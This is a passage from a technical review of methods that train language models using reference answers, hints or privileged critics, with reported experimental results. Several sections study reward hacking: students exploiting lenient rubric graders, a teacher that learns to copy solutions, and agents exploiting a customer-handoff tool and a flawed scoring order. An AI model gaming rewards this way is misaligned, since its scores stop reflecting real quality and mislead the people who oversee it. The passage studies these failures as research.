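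Most of the damage came from asking the model to reach a given answer, rather than from letting it see the answer. When Lee and colleagues kept the answer in the prompt but told the model to derive the result before stating it, the student scored 90.7%. Two more neutral instructions gave 93.7% and 94.3%.

They also tried the STaR recipe, showing the answer only for problems the model had failed. Adding the resulting solutions lowered the student's score by 4.0 points. GPT-J gained from the same step, but it was a far weaker model with much more room to improve. Its clearest gain outside arithmetic came on multiple-choice questions. Lee and colleagues found no loss on multiple-choice tests, where the student selects an option and may not need to derive much.

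### Hiding the answer in the text

One way to tighten the check is to reject solutions that state the answer early. Lee and colleagues split solutions written with the answer in view by whether they did this. A student trained on the early group scored 64.2% on MATH-500, and one trained on the rest scored 86.2%. Students trained on unaided solutions to the same two groups of problems scored 94.0% and 94.8%, so discarding the early group removes much of the harm but not all of it. Deleting only the line that first stated the answer, typically 1.4% of the text, worked about as well, raising the early group's score to 88.8%.

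What remains is text that depends on the answer without stating it. In *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) measure this dependence by comparing the model's uncertainty with and without the answer in its prompt. For a problem x, an answer a and reasoning r of N tokens, their "trajectory anchoring" is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big[H\big(p(\cdot\mid x,r_{<n})\big)-H\big(p(\cdot\mid x,a,r_{<n})\big)\Big],$$

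where H is entropy. A high value means that the answer makes the next token much easier to choose, even if the answer's own words never appear. A second measure counts words shared with the answer, and a third asks how much easier the answer is to predict once the reasoning is known.

Peng and colleagues used these measures to test an instruction not to reveal the answer until the end. On their rescaled scores, word overlap fell slightly, from 41.9 to 40.2, but trajectory anchoring rose from 47.5 to 52.5. They compare this to people who are told not to think of a white bear and then think of it more, though the measurements can't show that anything similar happens inside the model. A filter that searches for mentions of the reference would have selected the resulting text over text written without the instruction. A Qwen3-8B student trained on the resulting text did slightly better on single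 questions but worse on multi-turn conversations (35.5 against 38.2).

Lee and colleagues deleted one line after the model had written the text, whereas telling the model to keep quiet changed how it wrote. This may be why the deletion helped so much more.

Peng and colleagues instead propose that the model first write a skeleton of the reasoning, with steps labelled as planning, inference, checking and so on but without results, and then fill it in. This lowered all three measures and improved the students, even though the answer stays in the prompt. A skeleton can still reveal the hard part. For example, "rewrite the numbers with a common exponent" contains no results but nearly solves the ordering problem.

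In their most dramatic result, Qwen3-8B fell from 70.0% to 33.3% on AIME 2025 after training on ordinary answer-visible reasoning, and the skeleton method only brought it back to 40.0%. But the training questions came from a general chat site and included little competition mathematics, which probably caused part of the fall. In a smaller experiment on open-ended questions, answer-visible reasoning gave a score of 44.0, only slightly below the 45.2 from unaided reasoning.

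### Withholding the end of the solution

A model can't write its reasoning to fit an answer it hasn't seen. In *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) give the model the first 80% of the sentences in a human solution as a hint and withhold the rest, which usually includes the final answer. They prompt the model to solve the problem itself but allow it to follow the ideas in the hint. They then train on the correct solutions with the hint removed, as in STaR.

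Wu and colleagues tried this on 4,428 olympiad-level problems with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, making 64 attempts per problem with the hint and 64 without. The unaided attempts solved 68.6% of the problems and the hinted ones 70.8%. Of all the problems, 5.85% were solved only with the hint, nearly a fifth of those the unaided attempts had missed, and 3.61% were solved only without it. A second batch of unaided attempts would also have solved some problems that the first missed, so the hint doesn't account for the whole 5.85%.

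The researchers fine-tuned on hard problems only, those the model had solved in fewer than a quarter of 16 attempts. They mixed hinted solutions with the model's own unaided ones, and compared this with using the unaided ones alone. Averaged over three competition benchmarks, the two students were about equal after fine-tuning, at 46.4% and 46.7%. The difference appeared after reinforcement learning with a variant of GRPO:

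| Model at the start of reinforcement learning | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 67.1 | 60.5 | 39.8 |
| Fine-tuned on its own correct solutions | 68.3 | 60.8 | 38.3 |
| Fine-tuned on these and hinted solutions | 70.0 | 61.6 | 40.3 |

With 64 attempts per problem during reinforcement learning, the hinted solutions added an average of 1.5 points over the model's own solutions. With 16 attempts, they added 0.7. The proposed explanation is that reinforcement learning can build on the student's occasional successes on hard problems. Fine-tuning directly on the human solutions did clearly worse. These solutions are often terse and unlike anything the model would write, so they are not necessarily good training text, even when they are correct and written by a better mathematician.

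A solution can reveal its key idea even when the ending is withheld. In the ordering problem, the first 80% of a solution would probably include rewriting the numbers with a common exponent, leaving only the comparison of 5, 8 and 9. The student would then train on text that presents the decisive step without any search for it. Wu and colleagues report that their model nearly always produced its own reasoning even when it could see the full solution, but an audit of other teachers found that many copied the reference closely. Other methods use the same partial solutions as hints within reinforcement learning.

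### Scoring explanations by how well a student follows them

The checks so far look at the text or limit what the writer sees. Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, instead train the writer to produce explanations that suit a student. Their teacher, built at the company Sakana AI, receives a problem x and its reference solution s and writes an explanation e. A student model then reads the explanation without having seen the solution. Leaving out two small terms, the teacher's reward is

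$$\operatorname{avg}_k \log p_S(s_k\mid x,e,s_{<k})\;-\;\lambda\,\operatorname{avg}_n D\big(p_T(\cdot\mid x,s,e_{<n})\,\|\,p_S(\cdot\mid x,e_{<n})\big).$$

The first part is high when the explanation makes the solution easy for the student to predict. The second is the forward KL divergence from the teacher, which is given the solution, to the student, which is given only the problem and the explanation so far. It penalises steps that are likely only when the solution is given. Penaloza and colleagues penalise their teacher similarly.

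The penalty was essential. Without it, the teacher learned to repeat the solution instead of explaining it, because repetition makes the solution very easy to predict. Students trained on these repetitions averaged 34.1% on three mathematics and science benchmarks, down from 39.2% before training. When the teacher was trained with the full reward, its students averaged 49.5%.

For comparison, with the same training problems, cleaned-up reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a model almost a hundred times the size of the 7-billion-parameter teacher, gave 46.6%. The small teacher also did better with a 32-billion-parameter student (73.2% against 71.5%). However, it was first trained on examples of R1's reasoning, so it was not independent of the larger model.

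The reward score can also be used to filter explanations. Before any reinforcement learning, Cetin and colleagues had the teacher write 16 explanations per problem, ranked them by this score and trained a separate student on each rank. Students trained on higher-ranked explanations generally did better, with a correlation above 0.89.

A likelihood score can still rate a bad rationale highly. The rationale for the ordering problem opens with an unexplained guess, but with only six possible orders, even a student choosing blindly would give the right one a probability of one sixth. Averaged over hundreds of tokens, the guess lowers the score only slightly. Cetin and colleagues encountered a version of this problem and added a term for the single least likely token. Without that term and a matching one for the solution, the teacher padded its explanations to almost twice the length of R1's,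 and the students' average fell to 47.4%.

The score can also penalise a good step. A weak student might assign a low probability to looking for a common factor in 3009 and 2006, even though this is the step it needs to learn. A heavy enough penalty would leave only explanations the student could already have written.

### Explaining an attempt afterwards

In all these methods, the writer sees something that is missing from the prompt when the student trains on the text. *Shockingly Simple Self-Retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (Light, Cui and colleagues, 2026) keeps that information in the prompt. The model attempts a programming task, sees the available feedback, and writes a short account of a decision that mattered, the evidence for or against it, and when the lesson applies. The researchers then fine-tune the model to write that account given the task, the attempt and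 the feedback. They don't train it on the actions, and the model sees no earlier accounts when it attempts new tasks.

Everything the text relies on therefore stays in the prompt, and the text is not presented as a solution found without help. It is still unclear why learning to explain attempts should improve them. Light and colleagues suggest that the model uses the same weights for both, so learning to explain better what went wrong changes what it does next time.

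They trained Qwen3.5-4B on 767 tasks and tested it on held-out repairs to real software. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 such tasks, its solve rate rose from 44.2% to 49.2% after 20 updates, while GRPO reached 48.0% after 40. The lead over GRPO is only six tasks, but the new method was also much faster. It reached 49.0% in 1.3 hours, while GRPO took 8.3 hours to reach its result. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, the model started at 23.9% and GRPO reached 25.3%. The paper gives two figures for the new method, 26.8% and 29.0%, both higher than GRPO's.

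Removing the final test verdict from the prompt left the Verified score at 49.2%. The model could still see the results of any tests it had run itself, and these may have been enough. The source of the explanations the model learned from mattered more. Training on explanations written by a frozen copy of the original model gave 47.4%, and training on critiques from a separate model, GPT-6 Luna, gave 46.0%.

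The method can in principle learn from tasks on which every attempt fails, where GRPO gets no signal. Light and colleagues trained the model separately on single tasks that it had failed in all 64 attempts, and two of these reached solve rates of 1.75% and 3.29%. This is weak evidence of learning, since a model with a true success rate of 2% would fail all 64 attempts about a quarter of the time. There is more convincing evidence from a task that started with 2 successes in 64 attempts and reached a solve rate of 12%.

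The procedure does not check whether an explanation is true, so a model that attributes a failure to the wrong line of code trains on that explanation just as it would on a correct one. The average gain suggests that useful explanations outweighed mistaken ones on these tasks, where error messages and test output give the model a lot of evidence about what went wrong.

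## Reinforcement learning with the answer in the grader, the critic or the prompt

In reinforcement learning, the student trains on its own attempts instead of on text by someone who knew the answer. Training can still use the reference answer in three places. A grader can compare each attempt with it, and a critic can use it to estimate how well an unfinished attempt is going, without changing what the student reads while it writes. The prompt can also contain part of the solution as a hint, which the student reads before it writes the rest.

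### Graders and rubrics

The simplest grader is the exact-match check described earlier. The student gets only a score and has no better-informed teacher to copy, so in the drawer game it could learn to peek. But the grader checks only the last line, so both the good and the bad rationale for the ordering problem would get full marks.

Many questions, such as medical ones, have no single answer to match. There the grader can be a language model with a rubric, a list of criteria that it marks as met or not met. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a model writes the rubric from the question and its reference answer. It sorts the criteria into essential facts, important reasoning, optional style points and common pitfalls, and gives each a weight. The reward is usually the weighted share of criteria met,

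$$R=\frac{\sum_k w_k g_k}{\sum_k w_k},$$

where w_k is the weight of criterion k and g_k is 1 if the grader accepts it.

Suppose a rubric for the ordering problem gives weight 5 to the correct order and weight 3 to rewriting the numbers with a common exponent. The good rationale scores 1 and the bad one 5/8, an improvement on the simple match. But the bad rationale mentions exponents, so a grader might wrongly count it as meeting the second criterion, and training would then make such text more likely.

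Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often graders make this kind of mistake. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the grader. Every 25 steps, they had three stronger models check the criteria that the grader had newly accepted. They counted an acceptance as wrong only if all three rejected it.

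With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the share of wrong acceptances rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the student with the weaker grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the other student kept improving. The grader made three kinds of mistakes in roughly equal numbers: it accepted a response that met only part of a criterion, inferred a claim that the response never made, or accepted something merely related.

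A better grader can't make up for a gap in the rubric. Even with the stronger grader, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's responses had become more complete but less accurate and less concise. Most criteria rewarded mentioning something, so longer responses with more claims tended to score well.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no outside judges. They sampled responses from the student with the rubric in its prompt, then compared the probability it gave those responses with and without the rubric. The difference estimates the forward KL from the student with the rubric to the student without it. This estimate shrank while the student was actually improving and stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the peak in the stronger judges' scores, whereas the training reward kept rising.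 Within each run, the correlation between the estimate and those scores was at least 0.91 in absolute value.

Two other studies make such exploitation easier to test. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Wang, Hao and colleagues plant known biases in the grader, so they know what the student might exploit and can see when it starts to. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) compares the training grader with a stronger one on unfamiliar questions. It also tracks the training reward, because a remedy that only slows learning would reduce exploitation too.

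### A critic that sees the answer

GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. With a critic, the advantage can vary from token to token. The critic is a second model, trained alongside the student, that estimates the expected reward of an unfinished attempt. If h is the problem and the text so far, z is the reference, V is the critic's estimate and R is the reward for the finished attempt, the next token gets the advantage R − V(h, z).

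Suppose the student has differentiated 3x² + 2x − 5 correctly and from there reaches 14 in nine attempts out of ten. The critic's estimate at that point is 0.9. The steps up to there get +0.1 in each of the nine successes and −0.9 in the failure, which cancel out. The wrong product appears only in the failure and gets −0.9. After the wrong product, a critic given the answer lowers its estimate to about 0, so later tokens get almost no penalty and the student learns which step went wrong.

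Using the reference in this way doesn't change what the student learns on average. Each token's update is its advantage times ∇log π(y | h), where π is the student's distribution, y is the next token and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the student's weights. The critic's part of the average update is

$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb{E}_y\big[V(h,z)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid h)\big]&=V(h,z)\sum_y\pi(y\mid h)\,\frac{\nabla\pi(y\mid h)}{\pi(y\mid h)}\\&=V(h,z)\,\nabla\sum_y\pi(y\mid h)=V(h,z)\,\nabla 1=0.\end{aligned}$$

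V comes out of the sum because it doesn't depend on which token the student picks, and the probabilities always add up to 1. A good critic makes the updates less noisy and a bad one makes them noisier, but neither changes their average direction.

The drawer game shows the difference from imitation. Suppose the student peeks 20% of the time and otherwise opens either drawer with equal probability. Wherever the prize is, the student's expected reward is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.58, so peeking has an advantage of 0.9 − 0.58 = 0.32. Opening the left drawer has an advantage of 0.42 if the prize is there and −0.58 if it isn't, an average of −0.08. The student therefore learns to peek, even though the critic is given the prize's location.

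The derivation fails if z depends on the token. Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) point out in *Le Critique* that the critic's input may include the reference, or other attempts at the problem and their rewards, but nothing that comes later in the same attempt. A critic given the attempt's own reward would predict it perfectly, so every advantage would be zero and the student would learn nothing. The rule also excludes error messages from the student's finished program, although a teacher in self-distillation can use them.

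Robotics researchers developed such critics first and call the approach asymmetric actor-critic, where the actor is the student. Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan (2025), in *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms*, trace it to a 2018 method by Pinto and colleagues. Its critic received only the true state of the environment, which biases the update, as *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* notes. The derivation above doesn't cover this case because the method replaced the observed reward with the critic's estimate instead of subtracting the estimate from it. In the drawer game, the prize is in the same place before and after a peek, so a critic given only the prize's location would treat peeking as a loss of 0.1 with no benefit. Baisero and Amato corrected the bias in 2022 by also giving the critic the actor's history. *Informed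 Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (2025) extended the result from the full state to any signal that depends on the state.

These results show that the extra information does no harm on average, but not that it helps. Lambrechts and colleagues explained why it can help when the critic is linear in a fixed set of features. An actor with limited memory may treat two situations as the same although the hidden state is probably different in each. An ordinary critic does too, which adds terms to the bound on its error. Those terms disappear when the critic sees the hidden state.

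Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, argue that giving the critic the reference answer can help, even though a mathematics problem already determines its answer and the reference in principle adds no information. They reason that a limited model can learn the right estimate more easily when its input includes the answer.

The size of the benefit depends on the task. Venkatraman and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on Sudoku, filling one cell per turn, and on two sets of reasoning problems. Critics with privileged information led to a higher training reward than ordinary critics and GRPO-style averaging on all three tasks. The gain was largest on Sudoku, where an ordinary critic did worse than averaging. To judge a half-filled grid, a critic without the solution practically has to solve the puzzle. *SWEET-RL* (2025), an earlier experiment with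 agents that work over several turns, also found that judging individual actions became much less accurate without the reference solution.

On ordinary mathematics problems, giving the critic privileged information seems to improve the student's accuracy little. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026), a critic with privileged information explained 97% of the variation in reward at the last token, compared with 53% for a critic without it. Yet the students' accuracy differed by at most 0.9 points at batch sizes from 16 to 4,096, and by no more than 0.3 points on average over five benchmarks. The two critics were almost equally accurate near the start of a response and differed only later. By the last token the student has usually settled its answer, so a better estimate there comes too late to help much.

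Giving the critic the answers can also make a model overfit sooner. When Qi and colleagues did this while training a small model on 1,460 problems, the training reward rose faster. The score on AIME 2025, which was not part of the training data, also rose faster at first, but it peaked earlier and then fell. The derivation guarantees an unbiased update for the training problems, but this does not prevent the model from overfitting to them.

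### Hints for problems the student never solves

When the student always fails a problem, a critic helps no more than GRPO's group average, because an accurate critic predicts zero and every advantage is still zero. *POPE* (Privileged On-Policy Exploration; Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) puts the beginning of a human solution in the prompt so that some attempts succeed.

They first try beginnings of the solution of several lengths as hints and keep the shortest one with which the model, before training, succeeds at least once. If none works, they use a random piece shorter than a quarter of the solution. The prompt tells the model to study the partial solution and continue from where it stops. Training then uses each problem equally often with and without the hint. The model trains only on its own continuation, not on the text of the hint.

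The researchers chose problems that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had failed in all 128 attempts. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts on these training problems and on two competitions, AIME 2025 and the harder HMMT 2025. The "solved in 16" column gives the percentage of training problems with at least one success in 16 attempts.

| Training | Hard problems | Hard problems, solved in 16 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
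|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 7.4 | 48.1 | 29.1 |
| Reinforcement learning without hints | 13.6 | 32.9 | 49.6 | 31.0 |
| POPE | 15.5 | 42.5 | 53.1 | 37.8 |
| Fine-tuning on the human solutions | 2.0 | 12.4 | 33.9 | 24.5 |
| 1,000 easier problems added, no hints | 2.2 | 25.1 | 61.9 | 37.0 |
| 1,000 easier problems added, POPE | 14.0 | 36.4 | 62.0 | 40.5 |

Reinforcement learning without hints did surprisingly well on problems chosen for being unsolvable, apparently because a few lucky successes were enough to start the learning. Hints made a much larger difference when training also included easier problems, because without them the student improved on what it could already solve and neglected the rest. Fine-tuning on the same human solutions made the model worse at both competitions, consistent with Wu and colleagues' result.

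Qu and colleagues suggest that practice with a hint teaches the model to finish a solution from a promising point, so that without a hint it only has to reach such a point by itself. It also practises reaching one, because models often go back over the steps in the hint while they reason. To test the idea, they told the model to continue from the hint, a partial solution, without repeating or mentioning any of it. The model then solved more problems with the hint but fewer without it. Practice with a hint therefore seems to help more in later use without one when the model works through the hint again in its own words.

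### pi-Distill: training with and without the hint

In POPE, the model with the hint and the model without it share one set of weights, so improving one can improve the other. Penaloza and colleagues build pi-Distill on this sharing. The informed model is the teacher, the uninformed model is the student, and each role has its own objective.

For a task x and hint z, the teacher assigns a rollout o the probability p_T(o | x, z), and the student assigns it p_S(o | x). The teacher's objective is its expected reward minus the KL penalty introduced earlier:

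$$J_T=\mathbb{E}_{o\sim p_T}[R(o)]-\beta\,D\big(p_T\,\|\,\mathrm{sg}(p_S)\big),$$

where sg marks a quantity that the update treats as fixed. The student's objective uses the same rollouts, all written by the teacher:

$$J_S=\mathbb{E}_{o\sim p_T}\!\left[\frac{p_S(o\mid x)}{\mathrm{sg}(p_T(o\mid x,z))}\,R(o)\right]-\beta\,D\big(\mathrm{sg}(p_T)\,\|\,p_S\big).$$

The fraction corrects for sampling the text from the teacher instead of the student. A rollout that is half as likely under the student as under the teacher gets half the weight. When we average over the teacher's rollouts, p_T cancels, and the first term becomes the student's expected reward. This works only if the teacher has some chance of producing every rollout the student might produce. For example, if the teacher never peeks, the average leaves out any reward the student would earn by peeking. The second term is the forward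 KL from teacher to student, which by itself would pull the student towards the average of its teachers.

Training maximises αJ_T + (1 − α)J_S. Setting α = 1 trains only the teacher directly, but the student also changes because the two are the same network. Setting α = 0 trains only the student directly, and α = 0.5 trains both.

Penaloza and colleagues also test reinforcement learning on the student's own rollouts with a reverse-KL penalty:

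$$J_{\text{OPSD}}=\mathbb{E}_{o\sim p_S}[R(o)]-\beta\,D\big(p_S\,\|\,\mathrm{sg}(p_T)\big).$$

They call this OPSD too, although the method of Zhao and colleagues has no reward term.

The hints come from successful runs by DeepSeek-V3.1, a much larger model. Companies often hide their models' reasoning but show the actions, so the hints use only the actions, in three forms:

- Each tool call with its arguments, such as a request for the details of a customer named Kevin Lau.
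- The names of the tools alone, which leaves the model to work out the arguments.
- A summary of the run, written by the model in training.

The researchers trained on 45 tasks from TravelPlanner, in which an agent plans trips under constraints, and tested on 180 others. On tau-Bench, which simulates customer service, they trained on 500 retail tasks, 300 of them with hints. They tested on 115 other retail tasks and on 50 airline tasks, a domain not used in training. The researchers first had to fix both graders. Students exploited a tool that passed the customer to a human agent, so they removed the tool. TravelPlanner's original scoring checked easy constraints before hard ones, which led students into undesired behaviour, so the researchers tied each easy constraint to a related hard one.

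The table gives success rates in percent for Qwen3-8B, as the mean and standard deviation over three training runs.

| Training | TravelPlanner | tau-Bench retail | tau-Bench airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6 ± 2.2 | 3.4 ± 1.5 | 6.4 ± 3.0 |
| Reinforcement learning (RL) | 27.5 ± 1.0 | 23.9 ± 0.4 | 6.7 ± 3.1 |
| Fine-tuning on actions, then RL | 31.3 ± 2.8 | 23.5 ± 4.3 | 6.0 ± 2.0 |
| Fine-tuning on full reasoning, then RL | 32.3 ± 1.1 | 29.1 ± 2.1 | 8.0 ± 3.5 |
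| OPSD with a reward | 37.5 ± 1.5 | 27.3 ± 0.3 | 14.0 ± 5.7 |
| pi-Distill, α = 0 | 40.7 ± 1.1 | 31.1 ± 0.7 | 12.0 ± 6.0 |
| pi-Distill, α = 0.5 | 41.1 ± 7.2 | 30.6 ± 0.7 | 7.3 ± 1.2 |
| pi-Distill, α = 1 | 44.1 ± 2.2 | 29.7 ± 0.3 | 9.3 ± 3.1 |

The TravelPlanner result is the strongest. With α = 1, the student beat fine-tuning on DeepSeek's full reasoning by almost 12 points, although pi-Distill never used that reasoning. The student came close to DeepSeek-V3.1, which scored 45.0%. On the retail tasks, the best lead over fine-tuning on full reasoning was 2 points, about the size of the spread between runs, and DeepSeek-V3.1 was far ahead at 51.3%. The airline scores are weak evidence, because one task is worth 2 points and the spread is large. All the scores are probably somewhat too high, because each is a run's best average over three consecutive checkpoints, after a search over settings.

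Penaloza and colleagues then tested the best retail checkpoints on seven sets of questions that an agent answers with a search tool. Every model did worse on these questions after ordinary reinforcement learning than before training. For Qwen3-8B, both pi-Distill (with α = 0 or 0.5) and OPSD with a reward did better than fine-tuning on full reasoning followed by reinforcement learning. For the 4-billion-parameter model, fine-tuning on full reasoning followed by reinforcement learning did best, and OPSD with a reward made the model clearly worse. Neither new method improved a Llama model of similar size to Qwen3-8B.

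### When pi-Distill fails

Penaloza and colleagues looked for measurements on the untrained model that would predict success. One is the KL divergence between the model with the hint and the model without it. The student generally ends up worse when this divergence is larger at the start. With α = 0 on tau-Bench, the best hints were the tool names alone, which changed the model's behaviour least.

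The other measurement is how much the hint raises the model's score on the training tasks. Sometimes the hint lowers the score. Qwen3-8B did worse on TravelPlanner with its own summaries as hints than with no hint, and training only the student on the resulting rollouts gained almost nothing over ordinary reinforcement learning. Training the teacher as well fixed this, because the model could learn to use hints that had at first lowered its score.

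Training only the teacher can fail in a different way, because the teacher can learn to ignore the hint. This happened on tau-Bench when the hints were bare tool names. The divergence between teacher and student fell to almost zero early in training, even with no penalty to keep them close, and the student ended up worse than with ordinary reinforcement learning. Measuring the penalty against the original model instead of the current student made the results worse still.

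Training both roles together avoided most of these failures and came last in only one of 16 comparisons. A penalty above zero gave the best result in 17 of 21 configurations, though the best strength varied.

The results of OPSD with a reward depended more on how much the hint contained. Tool calls with arguments, the most detailed form of hint, worked best for both Qwen3 models on TravelPlanner and for the smaller one on tau-Bench. For Qwen3-8B on tau-Bench, the same form produced the largest divergence and the worst result. These comparisons don't isolate the cause, because changing the form of a hint also changes its content, its usefulness and the initial divergence.

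## Token-by-token targets from a copy of the model that sees the answer

Zhao and colleagues' on-policy self-distillation (OPSD) sets a target for every token of the student's rollout. The targets come from a copy of the student that has the reference solution in its prompt.

### One training step

1. The student receives a problem x and writes a rollout y. The program cuts it off after 1,024 tokens, even if the student has not reached an answer.
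2. The teacher receives the problem, the reference solution z, an instruction to solve the problem in its own way, and the student's rollout. It writes nothing. A single pass through the network gives its next-token distribution after every prefix of the rollout.
3. At each position, the program compares this distribution with the student's, using a clipped forward KL.
4. It averages the result over all positions and problems in the batch and updates the student. The teacher keeps the weights that the model had before training.

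The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,z)}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_S(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{n=1}^{|y|}\sum_{v}\min\left(p_T(v)\log\frac{p_T(v)}{p_S(v)},\;\tau\right)\right],$$

where |y| is the length of the rollout and τ is the cap that does the clipping. At position n, p_T(v) stands for p_T(v | x, z, y₍<ₙ₎) and p_S(v) for p_S(v | x, y₍<ₙ₎).

To see what an update does, leave out the cap for a moment. If s_v is the score that the network gives word v before the softmax, then log p_S(v) = s_v − log Σ_u exp(s_u). The forward KL is then a constant minus Σ_v p_T(v) s_v, plus log Σ_u exp(s_u). Its derivative is

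$$\frac{\partial D}{\partial s_v}=p_S(v)-p_T(v).$$

Gradient descent raises a word's score if the teacher gives the word more probability than the student does, and lowers the score if the teacher gives it less.

Suppose the student has written "f′(2) = 6·2 + 2 =" and the vocabulary has only four words. The last column of the table shows the student's probabilities after subtracting the derivative from each score once.

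| Next word | Student | Teacher | Share of the KL | Derivative | Student after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.64 | −0.45 | 0.56 |
| 12 | 0.30 | 0.05 | −0.09 | +0.25 | 0.21 |
| 16 | 0.20 | 0.05 | −0.07 | +0.15 | 0.15 |
| wait | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.03 | +0.05 | 0.08 |

The divergence falls from 0.45 to 0.21. In real training, the step changes the network's weights, so it changes the scores only indirectly and also affects other positions.

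Setting τ to 0.5 would remove nearly all of this position's effect on training. The share of the word "14" would exceed the cap and count as a constant, so the derivative for "14" would be +0.06 instead of −0.45, and the other three would all be smaller than 0.04. Zhao and colleagues added the cap because style words, such as "wait", "so" and "maybe", otherwise dominate the signal. In the smallest model they trained, the average divergence was 0.85 on style words and 0.14 on mathematical ones. Without the cap, accuracy fell as training went on. But the cap applies in the same way to style words and to correct answers that the student had given a low probability, and Zhao and colleagues did not tune τ.

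They also tested the direction of the KL on AIME 2025 with Qwen3-1.7B, which scored 36.7% before training. Forward KL gave the 43.9% and 41.1% quoted earlier, after 50 and 100 steps, while reverse KL gave 37.5% and 35.0%. One possible reason is that the derivative of reverse KL contains the student's probability as a factor. If the student gave "14" a probability of 0.001 and split the rest equally among the other words, both would push its score up, but the derivative would be −0.85 for forward KL and only about −0.01 for reverse KL. Forward KL can therefore teach the student a word that it would almost never have written. The test used thirty problems and one model, so it is weak evidence for a general rule.

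A simpler version compares the two models only on the token the student wrote. It uses log p_T − log p_S as that token's advantage, in place of the single advantage GRPO gives every token in a response. This takes less memory because the program doesn't have to store 150,000 probabilities per position. With Qwen3-4B, the full comparison did slightly better, and the student solved 84.1% of the AIME 2025 problems at least once in eight attempts, compared with 82.1% for the simpler version.

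Both versions treat the rollout as fixed, adjusting each word based on the text before it and ignoring how that word changes the text after it. Accounting for this effect adds a term to the gradient, but Hübotter and colleagues found no measurable benefit from doing so.

### OPSD, SDPO and SDFT

Three groups published nearly the same algorithm in January 2026. Hübotter and colleagues designed Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO) for problems without a reference solution. The student makes several attempts at a problem. For a failed attempt, the teacher sees a successful attempt at the same problem, the error message from the failed one, or both. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) introduces self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), which aims to teach a model something new without damaging what it can already do. SDFT starts from demonstrations,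 which are example responses by an expert or a stronger model.

| | OPSD | SDPO | SDFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the teacher sees | A reference solution | A successful attempt by the student, an error message, or both | A demonstration for the same problem |
| Teacher's weights | Frozen before training | Follow the student slowly | Follow the student slowly |
| Divergence | Forward KL, clipped | Reverse KL for code, Jensen–Shannon for other tasks | Reverse KL in the theory, forward KL best in practice |
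| Rollouts per problem | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Main comparison | GRPO | GRPO | Fine-tuning on the demonstrations |

The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far each of the two distributions lies from their mixture, so it treats teacher and student alike.

"Slowly" in the table means that after each update the teacher's weights φ move a small part of the way towards the student's weights θ:

$$\phi\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,\phi+\alpha\,\theta,$$

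with α between 0.01 and 0.05. A teacher that simply used the student's current weights would chase its own output, because each chance shift in the student would also shift the target. In SDPO's programming experiment, such a teacher gave a best score of 36.1% before training diverged. A frozen teacher gave 48.8%, and the slow average gave 49.3%. SDPO also has a version that mixes the current teacher's predictions with the original teacher's, and this reached 50.6%. Shenfeld and colleagues likewise found the current weights unstable, and they found a frozen teacher stable but worse than the slow average. The important thing, then, is to keep the teacher from moving as fast as the student. Letting it move at all adds much less, at least in SDPO.

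### Mathematics with OPSD

Zhao and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models on up to 30,000 mathematics problems with worked solutions. The student generated its rollouts with thinking mode off, while the teacher's prompt had it on, because this pairing gave the strongest signal on mathematical words. All tests used thinking mode. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025, with 12 attempts per problem.

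| Model | Before training | Fine-tuned on the solutions | GRPO, best | OPSD, step 100 | OPSD, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.1 | 35.8 | 37.7 | 42.5 | 43.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.2 | 58.6 | 62.7 | 61.4 | 63.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.8 | 59.8 | 64.0 | 63.4 | 64.8 |

The paper claims that OPSD matches or beats GRPO at every size. This is clearly true for the smallest model, but for the other two it holds only when each method's best scores are compared. At the end of its 100 steps, OPSD was 1.3 points behind GRPO's best with Qwen3-4B and 0.6 behind with the largest model. The best scores also combine results from different checkpoints. OPSD's 63.6% for Qwen3-4B uses the AIME 2024 result from step 25, the AIME 2025 result from step 50 and the HMMT result from step 75. The best single checkpoint averaged 62.8%, practically the same as GRPO's 62.7%.

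The comparison with fine-tuning is more convincing. Fine-tuning on the worked solutions made all three models worse, while using the same solutions to score the student's own attempts made none of them worse on average. Later replications cast doubt on how much of the improvement comes from the solutions.

### Programming and science with SDPO

SDPO's main result is on 131 contest problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. Qwen3-8B scored 27.9% before training, 41.2% after training with GRPO and 48.8% after training with SDPO. SDPO reached GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts. Training used a random half of each problem's tests, and scoring used all of them. The comparison between the two methods is fair, but the model was trained and scored on the same problems, so the result shows little about how well it would do on new ones.

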